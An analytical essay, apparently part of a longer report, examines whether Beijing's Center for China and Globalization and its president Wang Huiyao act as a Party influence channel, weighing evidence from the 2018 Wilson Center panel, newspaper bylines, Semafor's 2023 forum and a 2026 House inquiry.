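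Zichen Wang's newsletter, Pekingnology, is a smaller sign that CCG has some freedom to speak. Wang started it in 2020 without official approval, while working for Xinhua, and kept control of it after moving to CCG. A think tank that cleared every sentence with the authorities would probably not have taken it on.

### Has Wang broken with Beijing's line?

A stronger test is whether Wang has publicly opposed Beijing on something it considers essential, such as Taiwan, Xinjiang, support for Russia or the Party's monopoly on power. Chinese scholars occasionally do this. Feng Yujun, a Russia specialist at Fudan University in Shanghai, has consistently criticized the invasion of Ukraine and called on China to distance itself from Russia.

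MERICS warns that such cases are hard to interpret. A scholar like Feng may simply be brave. The authorities may also tolerate a few critics because they are useful, or may even have arranged the criticism to make a friendly voice more credible. MERICS considers such an arrangement more likely when the message appears in a foreign language or on a foreign platform, as much of Wang's commentary does. Even if he contradicted the official line in a Western newspaper, that would not prove his independence.

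He does not do this in his answers about China's political system and trade in *Competition is fine, but let's do it Olympic-style*, an interview that the Belgian magazine MO* published in September 2026. Wang credits China's success to a tradition of choosing officials by examination, its huge market and its long-term planning. When the interviewer points out that leaders such as Xi do not sit exams, Wang replies that they all got into university and then had to work their way up. He does not mention that voters cannot remove them.

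The interviewer asks whether China's large trade surplus is undermining globalization. Wang first describes this as a concern of "our foreign friends" and lists what China gives the world, including affordable goods and an extra $500 million for the World Health Organization. He then concedes that the interviewer has a point, since China now makes advanced products as well as clothes and shoes. On Ukraine, he argues that anyone who wants the war to end should involve China. Beijing would be comfortable with all of this, though an official spokesperson might not have conceded the point about trade.

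One interview cannot show that Wang never disagrees with Beijing on a core issue, and he may say more in private. But none of the disputes in 2020, 2021 or 2025 involved such a disagreement. In public, he and CCG have argued for more openness to foreigners and given space to complaints about clumsy propaganda and travel approvals. Taking these positions has some drawbacks in China, but they are all compatible with what the Party says it wants.

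## Western scrutiny of CCG as an influence channel

Wang's public agreement with Beijing worries his Western critics because foreign audiences may not treat him as a government spokesman. They think a think tank that looks independent can carry the Party's message to people who would discount it if it came from an official.

### The argument and the evidence it needs

*Commanding Ideas* (Rolland, 2020), a paper written for the National Endowment for Democracy, argues that think tanks in China, Russia and the Persian Gulf monarchies can get official talking points into another government's paperwork without an official's name on them. In Rolland's account, a researcher from such a think tank speaks at a conference, and a civil servant or parliamentary aide in the audience takes the analysis for independent work and repeats it in a memo. Rolland is a former adviser to the French defense ministry,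 and the endowment is a private American foundation that gets most of its money from Congress.

CCG can work as an influence channel only if foreigners believe it is independent, it carries the Party's views, its apparent independence makes those views more persuasive, and that persuasion changes what someone writes or decides.

CCG presents itself as independent. The East is Read calls it a "leading non-government thinktank" and cites a University of Pennsylvania index that placed it among the top 50 "best independent think tanks" in 2020. Rolland calls words like "think tank" false friends when authoritarian states use them, because they look familiar but mean something else. The comparison comes from a 2019 article on Chinese "economic diplomacy" by Martin Hála and Jichang Lulu for Sinopsis, a Czech-based research project, and it also fits "non-governmental" well. But Rolland cites the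 article for a general point about language, and Sinopsis's interview with Joske was about how to research the united front, so neither adds a finding against CCG.

It is harder to show that CCG carries the Party's views. A researcher would have to compare its output with the official line over several years, including the times when they diverged, or find instructions from officials. Rolland does neither. Rolland names CCG once, beside the Charhar Institute, another Chinese think tank, and asserts that such centers exist to create "a false impression of opinion pluralism", a strong claim about the founders' purpose that has no footnote. Rolland also describes how Hu Jintao, then China's leader, encouraged experts to advise the government, so Wang and Miao may simply have founded CCG to take up that opportunity.

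The evidence is weakest for the claim that CCG persuades Western audiences. Rolland concedes that one can rarely prove that authoritarian money changed what a Western think tank published, and that it is harder still to know what the think tank would have written without it. It is similarly hard to show that hearing Wang speak changed a diplomat's views. A researcher could test part of the claim, though, by showing readers the same article by Wang under two descriptions, "president of a nongovernmental think tank" and "adviser to the United Front Work Department", and seeing whether they trust it less under the second.

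Even so, Rolland does not want Western institutions to refuse all contact. Rolland accepts that most of them want better mutual understanding and that such meetings can be a useful back channel when relations between governments are bad, but asks them to look into a partner's links to the state before they engage.

### Does affiliation show influence?

Critics often rely on Wang's affiliations to fill these gaps. In *PRC Overseas Political Activities* (2021), a study of how Australia responded to fears of Chinese interference, Lancaster University political scientist Andrew Chubb describes an Australian case that shows why this is risky.

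In December 2017, Australia's government was defending its one-seat majority in a by-election in Bennelong, where more than 20 percent of voters are of Chinese origin. An anonymous letter on the Chinese platform WeChat urged Chinese Australians to vote the government out. Joske co-wrote newspaper reports about the letter, which became the key evidence that Beijing was interfering.

The letter did have a united front connection. According to Chinese-language media in Australia, it was the initiative of Yan Zehua, deputy director of a council that is affiliated with the Chinese Communist Party and promotes China's unification with Taiwan. But Chubb would expect a state-backed letter to spread widely on Chinese social media, and he found little sign that this one had. One Beijing-friendly news site had only the partial image that an Australian newspaper group had already published. Yan also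 said he had generally supported the Labor Party since a Labor government let him stay in Australia after the 1989 Beijing massacre. Another influential figure, with strong ties to the Chinese Communist Party's overseas propaganda system, publicly backed the government's candidate.

Chubb judged the evidence of interference weak, though he calls many concerns about Beijing's political activities abroad well founded. He asks what else should be visible if the Party were behind a particular act, then looks for it.

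For CCG, this would mean checking whether Wang's articles change when the official line changes, whether state media promote them, and whether other united front figures make the same points in the same week. The 2021 event on China's image is evidence against close official direction, since posts about it disappeared from Chinese media. Wang's answers to MO* magazine in 2026 could reflect direction, caution or sincere agreement, so they are weak evidence either way.

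The comparison with Bennelong is limited because Yan was a long-term resident of Australia, while Wang runs an institute in Beijing that the authorities could close. A Party tie is therefore stronger evidence of pressure on Wang than on Yan. Rolland's argument would hold even if Wang had no instructions, because a person can be useful to a government by being careful and agreeable.

### The Wilson Center panel

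The first big public dispute over Wang began with a panel on Chinese influence work, which the Wilson Center in Washington planned to hold on May 9, 2018. The center's notice introduced Wang only as founder and president of CCG. Two days before the event, the magazine Foreign Policy reported that he held a position in the UFWD. Senator Marco Rubio, who chaired the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, asked the Wilson Center whether it knew of the affiliation and called on the center to disclose it publicly.

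Sinocism, Bill Bishop's newsletter on China, quoted the Wilson Center's reply to Foreign Policy. The Wilson Center said it knew about Wang's affiliation and would disclose it during the panel. Robert Daly, who directed its Kissinger Institute, said people need to know the Chinese government's views to respond to them. This is a reasonable defense of the invitation, but an awkward one for CCG, because Daly presented Wang as a source of government views.

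By May 8, the event page no longer listed Wang as a panelist. Axios later wrote that he "bowed out", while another account says he never confirmed he would attend. The Wilson Center must have expected him, since it had listed him, and none of these accounts reports that the center withdrew the invitation. Wang most likely pulled out or let the invitation lapse once the panel had become partly about him.

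Bishop also reprinted Wang's biographies from CCG's website, which are better evidence than anything in Rubio's letter. The Chinese version listed membership of the UFWD's expert advisory group among Wang's current posts, confirming the advisory role that Joske reported in 2020. The English extract included other official connections, naming the WRSA and two bodies for overseas and returned Chinese, but not the UFWD. Axios reported that the English biography did not mention the UFWD role and that Wang deleted it from the Chinese one after Foreign Policy's report. Unnamed sources also told Axios that some of Wang's American contacts said he had denied the role.

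CCG replied at the time that the magazine's article "does not accurately reflect how nonprofits work in China". The reply has some merit, since the title may have involved little work. But it does not explain why Chinese readers could see the title and English readers could not. If the position was harmless, CCG could have listed it in both languages and explained what it involved. The charge that Wang obscured his ties is therefore well supported, at least for this position.

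Some critics have described closer ties between Wang and the UFWD than his biography supports. In 2021, the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, said he had been "a member" of the UFWD, which suggests he was one of its officials rather than an outside adviser.

Jonas Parello-Plesner of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, wrote an essay about the affair, *The Curious Case of Mr. Wang and the United Front*, in The American Interest two days after the panel. He was later one of the peer reviewers of Rolland's paper, so the two are not entirely independent sources on CCG.

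The panel went ahead without Wang. *Much ado about the United Front* (Goldkorn, 2018) contains the notes of one speaker, the podcast host Kaiser Kuo. Kuo thought Washington was overreacting to China's influence efforts, which he called clumsy, ineffectual and mostly defensive, meant to deflect criticism of China rather than set Americans against each other. He expected a free press and disclosure laws to deal with most of them, and feared that a harsh response would lead to racial profiling of Chinese scientists.

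Kuo's point about clumsiness was not about CCG, and it fits Wang poorly. Kuo was describing propaganda so stiff that Americans easily recognize it, whereas Wang has worked in Canada, writes for Western newspapers and knows how to concede a point. Kuo's faith in the press seems better founded in this case, since journalists found the UFWD post within days of the event.

The affair did little damage to Wang's standing in Washington. He had spoken at the gala of the Committee of 100, a Chinese American organization, the week before the panel, and on the same American tour he visited the Council on Foreign Relations, the Heritage Foundation and the Asia Society. He returned to the Wilson Center in 2019, and in 2020 he spoke on an online panel it held about climate diplomacy. The center's speaker page for him includes his 2015 appointment as a State Council counselor, which the 2018 notice omitted.

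In 2021, Wang and Daly were on the program of a summit in Beijing, along with scholars from Brookings and the Carnegie Endowment. The China Public Diplomacy Association, which China's foreign ministry founded, hosted the event. The Washington Free Beacon's *Top California Democrat and Think-Tank Titans Slated to Attend Chinese Communist Diplomacy* (2021) reported that Wang would share a panel with the majority leader of California's state senate. Rubio told the site that such meetings were "influence operations". A spokesman for Harvard's Belfer Center replied that its scholar was taking no payment and would speak "freely and critically", as he would anywhere. This reply addressed the suspicion that Beijing was buying the scholar's views, but not the concern that his presence made the event look more open than it was.

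### How newspapers describe Wang

In March 2022, The New York Times published an opinion article by Wang with an author note that described CCG as "a nongovernmental think tank based in Beijing". After complaints on social media, the paper added that he also "advises the Chinese government in that capacity", according to Fox News.

The new wording was an improvement but still muddled. Wang held his post as counselor by personal appointment, not "in that capacity" as head of CCG. The post may also have ended by then, since The Economist called him a former government adviser when it ran a column by him seven months later. The new wording also did not mention the united front, which was what the critics had complained about.

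In October 2022, *The Economist Publishes a Propagandist for the Chinese Communist Party*, an article in the conservative American magazine National Review, objected that The Economist had called CCG just "a think tank in Beijing". The article claimed that CCG "reports to" the United Front Work Department (UFWD), but offered no document or witness to support this. Axios makes a narrower claim, that CCG began under the Western Returned Scholars Association (WRSA), which the UFWD directs. CCG denies that even the WRSA oversaw it.

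The National Review article is more useful on what Wang wrote. In his column, he argued that China and the United States should revive academic exchange, and he blamed its decline on the pandemic and American investigations of researchers. The article points out that he left out the severity of China's own Covid policy. Its conclusion that "obscuring these things is the point" is a guess about his motive. Wang did write that he hoped China would open its borders, which is a mild way of saying that it had kept them closed too long. An author in Beijing might choose that wording out of conviction, out of prudence or on someone's advice, and the column alone cannot show which.

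### Semafor's Beijing forum

In March 2023, the American news startup Semafor announced a project with CCG called "China and Global Business". The project was to hold meetings in several countries before a forum in Beijing that October. Wang joined its board, along with a former governor of China's central bank and a former commerce minister.

Axios charged that Semafor had picked a partner with "a track record of misleading Western audiences" about its Party ties. It cited the deleted UFWD post and CCG's 2015 statement about its founding, and added that Wang's 2023 biography mentioned neither the UFWD nor the WRSA. The biography is weaker evidence than the other two, because Wang had left the WRSA's council in 2021 and people often omit former positions. CCG's spokesperson called it "inappropriate and insinuating" to suggest that Americans should be warned about the center.

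Justin Smith, Semafor's chief executive, wrote in Semafor that the company would pay CCG for local administration of its China initiative. He said corporate sponsors would cover the project's costs, with no money from the Chinese partners or the Chinese government. Washington Free Beacon's *Semafor Is Paying a CCP Front Group To Promote Its China Initiative* (2023) focused its criticism on the fee. But CCG was not buying Semafor's coverage, because Semafor was paying CCG. Any leverage CCG had came from access to Chinese officials and executives.

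Smith's main defense was that Chinese law requires foreign news organizations to work with local partners on such events. Semafor had chosen CCG and the China Public Diplomacy Association, which had hosted the 2021 summit. Smith wrote that Semafor kept "100% editorial and commercial control", and he recalled a 2019 event in Beijing at which a former US trade representative attacked China's trade practices in front of hundreds of Chinese and foreign leaders.

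The legal requirement explains why Semafor needed a partner, but not why Wang also needed a place on the board. Semafor's claim to full control is also hard to reconcile with its own account, in which its two partners would obtain the official approvals and formally invite Chinese speakers and audience members. Semafor's journalists could ask any question, but only of the people who attended, and Rolland's paper identifies selective invitations as one of the main ways authoritarian think tanks shape a debate.

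Smith wrote that Semafor had no illusions about how free Chinese executives and organizations are from the Party. That statement would tell readers roughly how to take CCG, but someone watching a panel months later might not have seen it. Axios noted that Semafor had not explained how it would tell its audiences about the Party ties.

American critics wanted more than disclosure of Wang's affiliations. Rubio accused Semafor of working with Party "apologists and members", though Wang is probably not a member, since his official role has been that of a prominent person outside the Party. Josh Rogin, a Washington Post columnist, wrote that influence operations "can only work if we enable them". Bishop had taken a softer line in 2018, when he thought Wang's appearances were fine as long as hosts disclosed all his affiliations and let audiences decide. Bishop's approach fits the evidence better,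 because the evidence documents Wang's affiliations but not an influence operation.

Semafor continued to invite Wang, who spoke by video at its World Economy Summit in April 2024 and praised the Belt and Road Initiative, as the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Prominent Media Outlet Hosted Communist Party Influence Group Member* (2024) reported.

### Congress and CCG's hosts in 2025 and 2026

Rubio's criticisms in 2018 and 2023 were those of one senator, not a finding by Congress. The House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigates Heartland China Association* (2026) announced an inquiry in April 2026 into the Chinese partnerships of an American group that brings officials from the Midwest and South together with Chinese counterparts. Neither the announcement nor the letter behind it names CCG. The letter mentions the China Center for International Economic Exchanges, a different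 think tank with a similar name.

The inquiry still matters to organizations that work with CCG. In the letter, the House Select Committee on China (2026) objects most to Heartland China's work with the Chinese People's Association for Friendship with Foreign Countries, which co-convened CCG's forum in May 2025. According to Chinese official sources cited by the committee, the association gave Heartland China the task of finding American mayors, lawmakers and experts for an October 2025 meeting in Wuhan. Heartland China left this out of its account of the event. If the sources are right, this is evidence that one organization assigned work to another. The public case against CCG lacks evidence of that kind.

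The letter also quotes the legal definition of "foreign malign influence", which covers hostile efforts that a foreign government directs or substantially supports, or that someone undertakes on its behalf. Shared opinions and a seat on an association's council would not be enough to meet this definition. The committee has requested records to determine whether Heartland China should have registered as a foreign agent, but has not shown that it should have. Because CCG is in Beijing, a similar inquiry would probably focus on its American partners.

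Years of criticism have not isolated CCG. American scholars joined its Washington roundtable in April 2025, and Les Rencontres Économiques in France had Wang's biography on its website in June 2026. Some hosts now publish fairly detailed biographies of him. The one from Optica, a scientific society for optics, lists his posts in bodies under the commerce and foreign ministries and also calls CCG "the leading Chinese non-governmental think tank".
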